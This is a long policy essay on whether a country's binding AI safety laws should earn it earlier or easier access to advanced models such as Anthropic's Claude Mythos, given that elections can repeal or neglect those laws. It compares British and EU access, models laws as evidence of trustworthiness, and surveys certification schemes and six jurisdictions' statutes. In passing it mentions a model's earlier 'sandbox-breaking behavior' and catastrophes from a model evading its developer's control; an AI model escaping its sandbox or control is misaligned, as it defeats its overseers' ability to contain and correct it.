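# Whether a Country's AI Safety Regulation Is a Reason to Trust It with Advanced AI Models When Elections Can Change the Rules

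## How access to advanced AI models came to depend on country

Advanced AI models are general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest capability available at the time. A few companies build them, and most of the leading ones are in the United States. Until the spring of 2026, these companies sold their best models to nearly anyone who would pay. In April 2026, the American developer Anthropic withheld a model called Claude Mythos from the public and gave it only to selected organisations, because a system so good at finding software flaws could, in its view, do great damage if misused. Other governments asked for access, but there was no agreed test for which of them should get it.

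One possible test for access is whether a country has safety regulation, meaning binding legal duties, rather than voluntary pledges, that are meant to reduce severe harm from AI. On this view, a country with such laws deserves access earlier, or on easier terms, than a country without them. The main objection is that once the country has the models, an election can bring in a new majority that repeals the laws or stops enforcing them.

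The supplying country is the one whose companies make a model and whose government can restrict its export. In the cases below, this is the US. The receiving country is the one whose government, firms or citizens seek access. Privileged access means access earlier than the public gets it, or with fewer restrictions.

### Forms of access

The most familiar form of access is a chatbot or programming tool that anyone can sign up for. Companies build safeguards into these products, such as the automatic filters for high-risk requests in Anthropic's public model Fable 5.2. When a filter blocks a request about hacking or most kinds of biology research, an older Anthropic model answers instead, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

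Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations that pass a vetting process. They get hosted access, which means they use the model over a network while it runs on computers belonging to the provider or a partner cloud company. Under this arrangement, the provider can refuse customers, watch for misuse, and cut off access later. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that customers must by default let the company retain their data for 30 days for safety monitoring.

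The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government evaluator, needs to test a model, ideally before release, to learn what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. This access can be limited to a few specialists for a fixed period. Testing helps a government understand a danger, but it does not by itself let a hospital or a power company use the model to repair its own software.

The last form is a copy of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Whoever holds a copy can run the model without the provider, remove its safeguards, and keep using it indefinitely. A change of government matters most for this form of access because the copy passes to the new government and every one after it, whereas a provider can end hosted access in the week a new government takes office.

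Each form of access can also go to different recipients. "Access for Germany" could mean access for a few analysts at the national cybersecurity agency, a bank in Frankfurt, or every resident with a credit card. These recipients differ in how well they guard the model, what they would do with it, and how much a national law affects their conduct. A criterion for sorting countries is therefore a rough guide to any particular organisation inside them.

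*Cut Off*, a commentary Leicht wrote soon after the Mythos release, gives three reasons to expect access to advanced models to remain scarce. First, developers fear misuse and distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the outputs of theirs. Second, computing power is short, so serving one more country or firm leaves less for the others. Third, once the US government has a say over who gets a model, it may use that power to win concessions on unrelated matters such as trade. Leicht expected new models to reach the US security services first, then trusted defenders, then vetted firms, with everyone else confined to limited products. He thinks this is a bad outcome and wants more data centres and better defences to avoid it.

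### Who got Claude Mythos, and when

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave defenders of important software early access to the model. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names eleven launch partners besides Anthropic, all American, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. It also mentions more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. The partners accessed the model through Anthropic's own service and three commercial cloud platforms.

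The UK's AI Security Institute began testing the model almost at once and published its results on the Monday after the announcement. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a clear advance on earlier models in simulated attacks on computer networks. The simulations had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected system.

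Authorities in the EU had much less information. Politico asked officials at eight national cybersecurity agencies about their dealings with Anthropic. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that only Germany's agency, the BSI, confirmed that it had opened talks, and it had not been able to test the model. ENISA, the EU's own cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with the company.

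Several European institutions then made requests. Germany's central bank warned in April that governments needed to ask for Mythos to protect their banks. The European Central Bank called in euro-area banks after learning that the model had found flaws in financial software widely used in the eurozone. The Next Web suggests that this pressure, along with a demand from finance ministers and approaches from the Commission, shifted Anthropic's position.

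In May, OpenAI got ahead of its main rival, Anthropic, by offering European partners GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of its latest model reserved for vetted cybersecurity defenders. The European Commission, the EU's executive, welcomed the offer, and a spokesperson said discussions with Anthropic were "not yet at the same stage". Tech Brew's *AI access becomes diplomatic currency* calls the offer as much a move against Anthropic as a diplomatic gesture, which seems fair given the timing.

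Commission officials went to San Francisco at the end of May to make their case for access. Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that the meeting was expected on Thursday 28 May, while Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* dates it to 29 May. Within days, Anthropic offered ENISA access. On 2 June it also extended Glasswing to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) puts the new total at roughly 200.

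The invitation did not give ENISA immediate access to the model. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, reported that the two sides still had to agree on arrangements for secure access on the European side. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes the 9 June launch of Mythos 5, for restricted use, and Fable 5, a safeguarded version for the public. A US export order soon forced Anthropic to switch off both models, and Washington lifted it only on 30 June. The next day the Commission confirmed that ENISA still did not have effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again, while access to Mythos 5 was restored only for approved US organisations.

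ENISA's access became public on 10 September, when the Commission said that the agency was testing Mythos 5. That was three months after selected partners had received it (Euronews, *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later*, 2026) and five months after Mythos was first announced. The terms allowed defensive use only. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not have. An insider quoted in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* said that the British institute had not received it either, so the UK's early start did not guarantee it every later version. OpenAI had meanwhile given ENISA GPT-5.6-Cyber and its flagship GPT-6 Astra (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026).

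Access became wider and more orderly in the autumn. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 by 10 November, and security teams and life scientists could apply to use it through standing verification programmes. In April they had needed a place on a list that Anthropic drew up. AISI and two other outside evaluators tested the underlying model before its release. On 30 November Anthropic opened the model to vetted security teams in the US public sector through an Amazon cloud service for government work, as announced in Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

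During the same months, the EU was building up its ability to test advanced models. The Commission and ENISA were drafting a blueprint for structured access to them, with a secure testing platform due by the end of 2026. The Commission's AI Office, which oversees advanced models under EU law, also set up a consortium led by the consulting firm Capgemini to develop ways to measure cyber risks and carry out assessments on demand, according to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*.

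### The British and European cases compared

The UK had no statute on advanced models, but its institute published test results on Mythos within a week, while the cybersecurity agency of the EU, which had a binding AI law (the AI Act), waited five months for access. If safety regulation had decided who got the model, the EU should have had it first.

The Decoder attributes the difference to technical capacity. AISI had £100 million of public money and more than 100 technical staff, had run at least 16 model tests, and could pay above normal government rates. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff, so headcount alone cannot explain much. But as recently as the previous autumn, the office was struggling to hire. Key leadership posts were unfilled, and its pay scales were too rigid to attract people from industry. This explanation is plausible, but it is The Decoder's inference and Anthropic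 has not confirmed it. The company declined to comment even when ENISA finally got access.

OpenAI's conduct suggests that capacity was only part of the explanation. OpenAI offered its restricted model to European partners in May, when the EU had the same law and the same staffing problems as in its dealings with Anthropic. EU regulation therefore does not explain why the two companies acted differently. The more likely reason is commercial strategy, perhaps along with different views of how dangerous each model was.

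Anthropic's published criteria for new partners also concern the organisation and do not include its home country's AI law. According to *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any new partner's code could be catastrophic, in most cases affecting more than 100 million people, and each partner had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access.

The comparison is imperfect for two reasons. First, AISI and ENISA do different jobs, and AISI's closer European counterpart is the AI Office, so the two waits are not quite comparable. Second, the EU's law gave it little power over Mythos in April. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico that the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not put the model on the market, a step that would have triggered binding obligations. The Commission's power to demand access to models was not due to begin until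 2 August.

ENISA got access less than six weeks after that date, so the law may have helped. The evidence is thin, though, because Anthropic had made its offer two months before the power began, and the Commission itself credited "constructive collaboration". Even if the law did speed things up, it would have done so by giving the Commission leverage over the company, rather than by leading the company to conclude that Europeans could be trusted with the model.

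In 2026, access depended on technical capacity, working relationships, the importance of the software at stake, company strategy, and permission from the US government. That does not mean access should depend on these things. Anthropic chose its first partners quickly and under its own constraints, and a company in that position will tend to favour organisations it already knows. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, told Politico he found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle these risks. If safety law is a good guide to which countries will handle a model responsibly, leaving it out of the April decisions was a mistake that a better procedure could correct.

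### What it would mean for regulation to be a criterion

The claim that regulation should be a criterion for access has three readings, and they have very different consequences.

Regulation could be a necessary condition for privileged access, so that no country without a binding safety law gets it. In April 2026 this rule would have excluded AISI and prevented one of the first independent assessments of what Mythos could do. Regulation could instead be a sufficient condition, so that any country with such a law qualifies. ENISA should then have had Mythos in April, although in June ENISA and Anthropic were still working out how to keep the model secure. Or a supplier could treat regulation as one piece of evidence, along with the recipient's security, past conduct and intended use. A good law might then decide a close case, but would seldom be enough on its own.

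The objection from elections is strongest against the second reading, which treats the law as sufficient reason for access, because repeal would leave nothing to justify that access. The objection is weaker in principle if the law is a necessary condition, since repeal would then end the access, provided the supplier can still withdraw it. If the law is only evidence, the chance of repeal makes it less valuable but not worthless. How much less valuable depends on how often governments actually reverse such rules.

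Repeal is only one of four ways a government can let down a supplier that trusted its laws. It is the easiest to notice, because a legislature has to vote or a minister has to sign something. Weak enforcement is harder to see from abroad, because the duties stay in force on paper while the regulator lacks the staff, money or political backing to apply them. The AI Office's hiring troubles show that this can happen without anyone deciding on it. Regulatory reversal includes both repeal and non-enforcement, as well as weakening or delaying a rule already adopted.

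A poorly designed law may fail to address the danger from the day it takes effect, even if no later government reverses it. For example, a law whose duties begin only when a company puts a model on the market would not cover the company's most dangerous model if the company did not release it.

The fourth way is that the government itself misuses the access. A model that finds software flaws for defenders to repair will also find flaws for an intelligence service to exploit. Leicht writes of the US National Security Agency that an agency with a stock of undisclosed flaws would like to know which of them a new model can find, so that it can use them before anyone repairs them. A receiving government could have the same motive. It could act on it before or after an election, with its safety law still in force, and the supplier might find out late or never.

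## Why a safety law might be a reason to trust a country

A safety law could matter to a supplier in four ways. It may restrain the people who use the model. It may give the authorities a way to investigate misuse and compensate victims. It may reveal something about the government that passed it. It may also be part of a bargain in which the government regulates AI in exchange for access to models. These arguments depend on different facts, so a law can support some of them and not others.

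### Restraint on users

People who expect punishment for misusing a model are less likely to misuse it. Suppose a bank in Frankfurt gets a model that finds software flaws. If German law forbids the bank from using the model on other people's systems, and a regulator checks, the bank has a reason to comply even if the supplier isn't monitoring it.

A safety law is a reason to trust a country only if it binds the organisation that receives the model, covers the use that worries the supplier, and carries penalties that are enforced. A law that only requires developers to test their models before release places no obligations on a bank that rents a model from an American company. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) outlines rules that would come closer to meeting these conditions. Regulators would control access to a model after its release and require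 security measures against unauthorised copying of its weights. Operators of large data centres would have to report customers who use advanced models for high-risk purposes.

Even a law like that may not cover the users who worry a supplier most. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves defence and national security out of its survey because AI laws so often exempt them. The EU's AI Act, for instance, does not apply to systems placed on the market exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. Other rules may govern those uses, but governments often don't publish them, and outsiders then cannot tell whether any exist. A supplier that fears an intelligence service will hoard the flaws a model finds gets almost no reassurance from a civilian safety law.

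The role of a national law also depends on the form of access. The law adds to the provider's own controls when the provider hosts the model, but it may be the only restraint left when the country holds a copy of the weights.

### Investigation and remedies after harm

No law will prevent all misuse, so the supplier may also care whether the receiving country can find out who was responsible, stop them and hold them liable. A company that provides hosted access may see from its records that an account did something alarming, but it needs the local authorities to search an office in that country or compel an employee to testify. If the law also obliges organisations to report serious incidents, the supplier may hear of harm that its own monitoring missed.

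This argument holds only if the country has an investigator with enough staff and independence to pursue powerful local organisations, including public ones, and courts that will hear the victims. Rich countries do not always have both. Trager and colleagues point out that existing American liability and consumer-protection law has significant limitations here, and that victims of many AI harms might struggle even to establish a right to sue. They want new penalties for breaching standards of responsible development and release. Victims may also live in a third country and have no practical way to bring a claim where the misuse took place.

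An AI statute is only one source of such powers. Breaking into someone else's computer is already a crime in most countries, whatever tool the intruder used, so a country with no AI law may still be able to prosecute much of the misuse that worried Anthropic in April 2026. A supplier relying on remedies should therefore assess the police, prosecutors and courts before the AI statute. Remedies also suit moderate harms better than severe ones, because a company can compensate customers for a leaked database but no court award can make up for the deliberate release of a pathogen.

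### A law as evidence about the government

A safety law can be evidence about the government that passed it, even if the law restrains no one. Passing a law takes parliamentary time and usually displeases someone, so a government that does it probably cares about the problem at least a little. How much this should raise a supplier's trust depends on how much more likely a government is to pass such a law if it would handle an advanced model responsibly than if it would not.

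Suppose, for illustration, that the supplier thinks a government is as likely to be reliable as not, and that 60% of reliable governments and 30% of unreliable ones adopt a safety law. Among 100 reliable and 100 unreliable governments, 90 would have the law, and 60 of those 90 would be reliable. Seeing the law therefore raises the chance that the government is reliable from 50% to 67%. In general, the new odds are the starting odds multiplied by the ratio of the two adoption rates. Here that ratio is 2, so even odds become two to one.

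The same law does less to justify trusting a country that begins under suspicion. If the odds that its government is reliable start at one to four, a 20% chance, the law raises them to one to two, or 33%. The government is still more likely to be unreliable than not.

The ratio also depends on how burdensome the law is and why a country passes it. The table keeps the starting odds even and varies the adoption rates.

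| Kind of law | Reliable governments that adopt it | Unreliable governments that adopt it | Odds of reliability after seeing it | Chance of reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 60% | 30% | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Cheap to pass | 90% | 75% | 1.2 to 1 | 55% |
| Copied to win access | 80% | 60% | 1.33 to 1 | 57% |
| Costly to pass and keep | 40% | 10% | 4 to 1 | 80% |

A law that is easy to pass gives a supplier little reason to trust a country, because nearly every country has one. This is a real concern with countries that have no advanced AI developers of their own, since they can easily copy strict rules for developers that nobody at home has to obey. A law is better evidence when it requires the government to do something difficult, such as funding a regulator properly, fining well-connected companies, or limiting its own agencies.

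The lack of a safety law is also evidence about whether a government is reliable. In the starting example, a government without the law has a 36% chance of being reliable. If the law is easy to pass, that chance falls to 29%, because failing to pass an easy law is a worse sign. But a government can have innocent reasons for not having a statute, and other evidence, such as the UK's testing institute, can outweigh the lack of one.

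That example also shows a risk of double counting. Governments that fund a capable testing institute may well be the ones that pass safety laws, so a supplier that already knows about the institute would learn less from the law than the table suggests.

Some governments will pass safety laws for show, so a law can be a poor reason for trust even if no election changes it. Private certification has a similar problem. Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021), in *AI Certification*, warn of two common failures: organisations display the symbol without substantially doing what it stands for, or the programme does not achieve its stated goals. They were writing about AI systems and organisations, not legislatures, but the analogy seems fair. A supplier can address the problem by looking beyond the text of the law to inspections, staffing and penalties. If it counts only enforced laws, it moves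 from the second row of the table towards the fourth.

A safety law is evidence about the government that passed it, but access may last into the next government's term. In the starting example, the law raised the estimated chance that the government is reliable from 50% to 67%. If a new government's reliability is unrelated to its predecessor's, its chance of being reliable is still the original 50%. With a 40% chance that a new government takes over while access lasts, the chance that the government in office at the end is reliable is 0.6 × 67% + 0.4 × 50%, or 60%. This is lower than 67%, but still higher than the 50% estimate without the law.

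That assumption is probably too pessimistic for countries where the same civil servants and courts stay in place under every government, since a country's reliability depends partly on them. A law that has survived a change of government is also better evidence than a new one, because the new government's decision to keep it is further evidence. If 80% of reliable successors would keep an inherited law and only 40% of unreliable ones would, then the odds that a successor is reliable rise from even to two to one once it has had a real chance to repeal the law and has kept it.

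### Access as a reward for regulation

When a supplier offers access to countries that regulate AI, a government with no interest in AI safety may pass a law simply because it wants the model. The bargain still works as long as the government keeps the law and the law does some good.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by a group that included Bengio and researchers at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, discusses using access to AI as an incentive for countries to accept rules on it. One body it considers is a Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it. Countries could get access to the Collaborative's safe technology in return for joining a regime that requires stricter regulation or limits on military AI. The paper presents this as a more speculative use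 of the Collaborative than spreading benefits to underserved societies. It also says that future regulations might limit access in places with inadequate AI governance, but does not recommend this.

The bargain conflicts with the argument from evidence. The better the reward for a safety law, the more governments will pass one to collect it, and the less anyone can learn from the law about any of them (the third row of the table). A supplier that starts rewarding safety laws therefore cannot treat them as being as strong evidence as before, and has to check how governments act.

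The exchange will hold only if the benefits of access outweigh the burden of regulation for the receiving country. The supplier must also be able to stop delivering if the country stops regulating, which is easy with hosted access. Finally, the receiving country has to believe that the supplier will keep its word. After the US export order of June 2026, a minister who had just pushed an unpopular AI law through parliament in exchange for Anthropic's models would have had to justify the deal.

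There is modest evidence that such bargains can work. Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that international treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, but that those tied to trade were much more likely to succeed. AI access is not quite ordinary trade, and the study covers treaties in general, so the result supports the basic idea but not any particular scheme.

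### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues work out such a scheme in detail and call it jurisdictional certification. A new International AI Organization would certify countries whose rules and oversight meet an agreed standard, while national regulators would deal with the companies. Trager and colleagues chose this division partly for security. International inspectors who examined the leading developers directly would learn how to build advanced models, and that knowledge might leak.

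A group of willing states would start the process, and could set up the organisation without a treaty. The organisation would write minimum standards with national regulators. In one version, a country would have to require licences for models trained with more than a set amount of computation (for example, 10²⁴ operations), for the companies that train them, and for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. The organisation would then examine whether the country had put the standards into its statutes and could reliably enforce them. This would probably include a test of results, like the one used by the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering.

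Certified countries would use trade to put pressure on uncertified ones. They would refuse to import products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also restrict exports to those countries, including specialised chips and AI models. Most of the scheme is aimed at countries that build AI, but the export restrictions would also affect countries that only want to use it.

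This brings the scheme close to the criterion for access. However, Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for exports of sensitive technology, because governments already weigh other factors when controlling such exports. Certification also requires proof of enforcement, so a country could not qualify just by passing a statute.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack 2024) describes a basic and a strong version of enforcement. In the basic version, each participating country chooses whether to restrict trade with uncertified jurisdictions. In the strong version, a country must write those restrictions into its own law before it can be certified. International agreements usually depend on someone finding the political will to punish violators, but under the strong version punishment is the default and governments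 have to organise to prevent it.

### Sharing benefits and withholding chips

The certification scheme works mainly by exclusion. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) adds a reward and combines three commitments. Members would regulate their own advanced AI to prevent catastrophes, share the benefits of safe systems (especially with countries that would otherwise miss out), and work together to stop non-members from undercutting them. The shared benefits would compensate countries for the burden of regulating, and export controls on chips and cloud computing would keep non-members from gaining an advantage by having no rules.

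Benefits could include subsidised access to advanced models, reserved computing capacity to run them, help adapting them to local needs, or cash. O'Keefe would largely let the recipient countries choose. He also recognises that the package may have to compete with Chinese technology offered with fewer conditions. A country that can get a good enough model elsewhere has less reason to accept regulation in return for these benefits.

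O'Keefe's plan makes regulation a duty of membership, but he does not claim that adopting a law proves a government trustworthy. The plan already assumes a fair amount of trust. He writes that it works best if private companies do most of the development and members regulate them rigorously and in good faith. He doubts that this will always hold, since governments may regulate their national champions leniently or build advanced systems themselves for security reasons. He also leaves open whether only democracies should be allowed to join.

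Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes rewarding countries that regulate AI with access to advanced chips. His plan has four institutions. The first is national regulation triggered by the amount of computation used to train a model. The second is an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would harmonise the national rules and check that countries followed them. The third is a Secure Chips Agreement, which would bar countries without a certified regulatory regime from importing advanced chips. The fourth is a joint project of the US and its allies to train advanced models.

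Trager and colleagues want an organisation that certifies countries. Belfield's agency would monitor companies and facilities, and might inspect data centres itself, though he regards this as a difference of degree. Closer monitoring would help anyone worried that a law exists only on paper, because it produces evidence of what companies actually do. It is also more intrusive, and Ho and colleagues warn that intrusive monitoring makes agreement harder to reach.

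Rationing chips is different from rationing access to a finished model. A country needs many chips to train an advanced model or run one at scale, but a hospital or power company in a country with few chips can still use a hosted model over the internet. Belfield's proposal is therefore more relevant to which countries should be able to build and run advanced AI than to who should be allowed to use Mythos.

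### When a member weakens its rules

These proposals require a country to keep up its regulation. Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a country holds its certificate by achieving and maintaining full compliance, and the threat of losing access to other members' markets is meant to keep it compliant. Trager, Kreps and Harack write in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a country could go without a certificate and lose valuable trade if its rules are lax or it fails to enforce them, so repealing a safety law and quietly neglecting it would both put the certificate at risk.

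But their account of the scheme includes no procedure for withdrawing a certificate. It does not specify how long a country would have to repair its law, who would decide, or what would happen to technology the country had already received. In finance, FATF's *grey list* (2026) names countries that have agreed to fix weaknesses by a deadline under closer monitoring. A similar intermediate status for AI would give a supplier an option between ignoring a weakened law and cutting off a whole country.

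The strong version of enforcement would make it harder for a new government to leave the agreement quietly, because it would have to change its trade law as well as its safety law. But it also creates a risk, which Trager and colleagues acknowledge, that if a key state left, others might follow and the agreement might shrink to the basic version or collapse. Because the agreement might depend on a few large markets, an election in one of them could undo the agreement as well as that country's own rules.

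O'Keefe proposes detecting backsliding through international inspections, reviews by other members, and the intelligence and diplomacy of the most influential states. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of advanced hardware and software. O'Keefe warns that badly designed benefit sharing could let a country abandon the agreement and keep computing hardware and model weights. Benefits should therefore be useful to the recipient without leaving it with these assets if it defects. Of the forms he lists, subsidised access to a hosted model fits best, because the provider can end that access.

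Belfield wants monitoring that would show whether countries were breaking their agreements, at first through documents and remote technical checks and later through visits to data centres. Only countries that complied with the agency's safeguards could import advanced chips. An import ban would not affect chips already delivered, but his plan for the Secure Chips Agreement also includes a registry of chips, random audits and, later, control features built into the hardware. These would at least help the other members know which chips a defector still had.

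Ho and colleagues treat the weakening of safety rules mainly as a monitoring problem. Where countries have reasons to undercut each other's commitments, an international body might rely on self-reporting, review national rules and their enforcement, or even inspect large data centres. Self-reporting is the easiest to agree on, but it would be a poor way to catch a government that had stopped enforcing its law and wanted to hide it.

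### Countries without regulators, and whose standards count

Any rule that makes regulation a condition of access shuts out countries that cannot afford to regulate. Qualified staff are scarce and expensive, and even the EU struggled to hire them. A poor country might be denied a model that it would have guarded carefully and used only to repair its hospital software.

Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would monitor companies directly for any country that asked, saving that country the cost of building a technical agency and keeping it up to date. It would also send experts to help set up national systems. The country would still have to provide the legal penalties, since the organisation could find a breach but not fine anyone for it. The proposal is good in principle, but the service has to exist before the condition applies. Otherwise, poor countries will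 be locked out for years for lacking something nobody has yet offered them.

The objection is weaker if a law is only one piece of evidence, because a supplier can then accept other evidence from a country without a regulator, such as the security of the hospital that wants the model.

A second complaint is that the criterion lets the supplying country write laws for everyone else. Receiving countries elect their own governments, and their voters may want different rules. The complaint is fair when one country supplies the best models, because refusing its terms means doing without those models. It would be even fairer if the supplier demanded laws it had not passed at home.

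Part of the answer is to keep the demand narrow. O'Keefe would limit the common standards to catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. Harm on that scale crosses borders, so a supplier has a legitimate interest in how another country prevents it, but not in how that country handles, say, AI in job interviews. Trager and colleagues would also let governments choose their own legal mechanisms for meeting the standard, and want countries with and without leading AI industries on the organisation's board. They accept that the leading countries may need a larger say, because those countries might not join otherwise.

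International trade law supports the same conclusion. Trager and colleagues argue that it probably permits restrictions on AI products that are needed for safety or security, provided they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism. It also relies heavily on international standards to distinguish legitimate restrictions from these abuses. A supplier that applied a published standard to every country, including friendly ones, would be in a better legal position than one that required a safety law only from governments it already distrusted.

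## What AI safety laws bind, and whether they are enforced

A supplier that wanted to hold every country to one standard would first have to decide which laws meet it. "AI safety law" can mean an EU regulation with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, or a Japanese statute with no penalties. Such laws can differ in whom they bind (developers, the organisations that deploy their models, users, or the state), which harms they cover, and whether they exempt national security. They can also differ in who enforces them and with what powers, and in whether the enforcer has ever sanctioned anyone.

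### The laws of six jurisdictions

The EU's AI Act binds providers, the companies that develop a general-purpose model and put it on the EU market. All providers must document their models, and those whose models carry "systemic risk" must also test them adversarially, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents. The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, though a provider can argue that its model is an exception.

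A voluntary Code of Practice supplies most of the detail. According to *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, signatories such as Anthropic must finish a full risk assessment two weeks before a model reaches the EU market. They may release the model only if they find the risk acceptable.

California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU threshold, and puts most of its duties on the largest developers. They must publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as a chemical weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. CMS notes that the law does not forbid companies from releasing models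 with such risks. The maximum fine, which CMS puts at $1 million per violation, is small for a company with billions in revenue.

New York's RAISE Act is similar, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws lost their strictest provision before they were signed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that an earlier version of each bill required developers to hire outside evaluators. The final versions only require developers to disclose whether they did. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires outside evaluation.

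These are state laws, and the US has no federal equivalent. A June 2026 executive order set up only a voluntary scheme for companies to show the government their models before release. A rule that gave access only to countries with a national AI safety statute would exclude the US.

South Korea's AI Basic Act is a binding national law that covers companies that build services on AI as well as developers. Its duties for the most powerful models apply only if a model was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, has state-of-the-art capability, and has potentially severe effects. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but would not be subject to these Korean duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least a year after the law took effect in January 2026.

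Japan's AI law of 2025 asks companies to cooperate with government policy and lets the government investigate problems and give guidance. It has no penalties, but Japan's rules bind companies more than that suggests. A Japanese expert interviewed for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* said that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". Japan also requires generative AI that the government buys to be tested before release and after a major update.

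The UK has no statute on advanced models. Its binding rules on general-purpose AI are in the Online Safety Act 2023 and the Crime and Policing Act 2026, and none of them imposes a duty on a model's developer. AISI tests the models that companies choose to submit but cannot order changes to them.

| Law | Whom it binds | Harms covered | National security | Enforcer and maximum fine | Sanctions known by early December 2026 |
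|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model rules | Providers, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | Catastrophic risks, disruption of critical sectors, violations of rights | Exempts systems exclusively for military, defence or security use | AI Office; 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None; information requests only |
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, mainly the largest | Mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage | Does not govern federal agencies | State attorney general; $1 million per violation | None |
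| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of advanced models | Similar to California | Does not govern federal agencies | State attorney general; $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | Not yet in force |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | Developers and companies using AI in their services | Infrastructure, health, rights, financial stability | Exempts AI solely for defence or security, as defined by decree | Science ministry; 30 million won | None; grace period |
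| Japan AI law | Companies, through a general duty to cooperate | No specific list | No binding duties to exempt anyone from | Central government; no fines | None possible |
| UK (no statute on advanced models) | No developer of advanced models | Online harms and crimes, under other laws | Not applicable | AISI, by agreement only | None possible |

### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

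The Mapping study, published in August 2026, examined similar questions in twenty jurisdictions with no frontier AI developer. They included the EU, the UK, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, India, Kenya and the United Arab Emirates, but not the US or China. Between 8 June and 30 July, five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' guidance, and outside experts reviewed the results for each jurisdiction. The researchers looked for four kinds of rule: duties to assess large-scale risks, duties to evaluate models, prohibitions with monitoring, and duties to report serious incidents. They recorded each provision separately, noting its legal force and whom it bound, and also recorded when a completed search found nothing.

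They found 101 relevant documents containing 382 provisions. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions addressed at least three of the four areas, so most can show a supplier some relevant provisions. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and ten jurisdictions had no binding provisions. The EU and Brazil together accounted for more than half of the binding provisions, and Brazil's covered the courts, elections and crime.

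Rules on testing show most clearly how little of what is written is binding. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating AI. Only six were binding, and only two of those applied to the company that built the model, one in the EU's AI Act and the other in South Korea's. (The study's abstract says that no jurisdiction outside the EU has such a duty, which is inconsistent with its own account of the Korean law.) Under 90 of the 136 provisions, the organisation could do the testing itself. Most provisions did not say what result would count as a failure.

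The study also proposes a test for incident reporting, under which an enforceable duty needs someone to report to, an event that triggers the report, a deadline, and a consequence for not reporting. Among 27 reporting provisions, only three stated both a deadline and a consequence. Two were in EU law, and the third applied to the Brazilian judiciary. Even the EU's duty on developers of the most powerful models failed the test, because it requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline. South Korea's AI law had no reporting channel, though a draft rule was out for consultation.

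Eleven jurisdictions had a body to evaluate AI models, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. The others could publish a worrying result, but any response was up to the company.

The study's percentages cannot be generalised to all countries, because the researchers chose the twenty jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random. They also derived their categories partly from the AI Act, which favours the EU. And they coded the text of the rules without observing how organisations respond to them, which can make a country's regulation look weaker than it is, in Japan and elsewhere. For example, the central bank of the United Arab Emirates issues AI guidance that is formally optional, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. The study is good evidence that few countries have binding rules for developers, but weaker evidence of how organisations in those countries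 behave.

### Customers and intelligence services

Most of these laws bind the supplier rather than the recipient. When a bank in Frankfurt uses Mythos over a network, the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on Anthropic, however careful the bank is. An American developer that looks at how Europe regulates advanced AI will therefore find largely rules for American developers.

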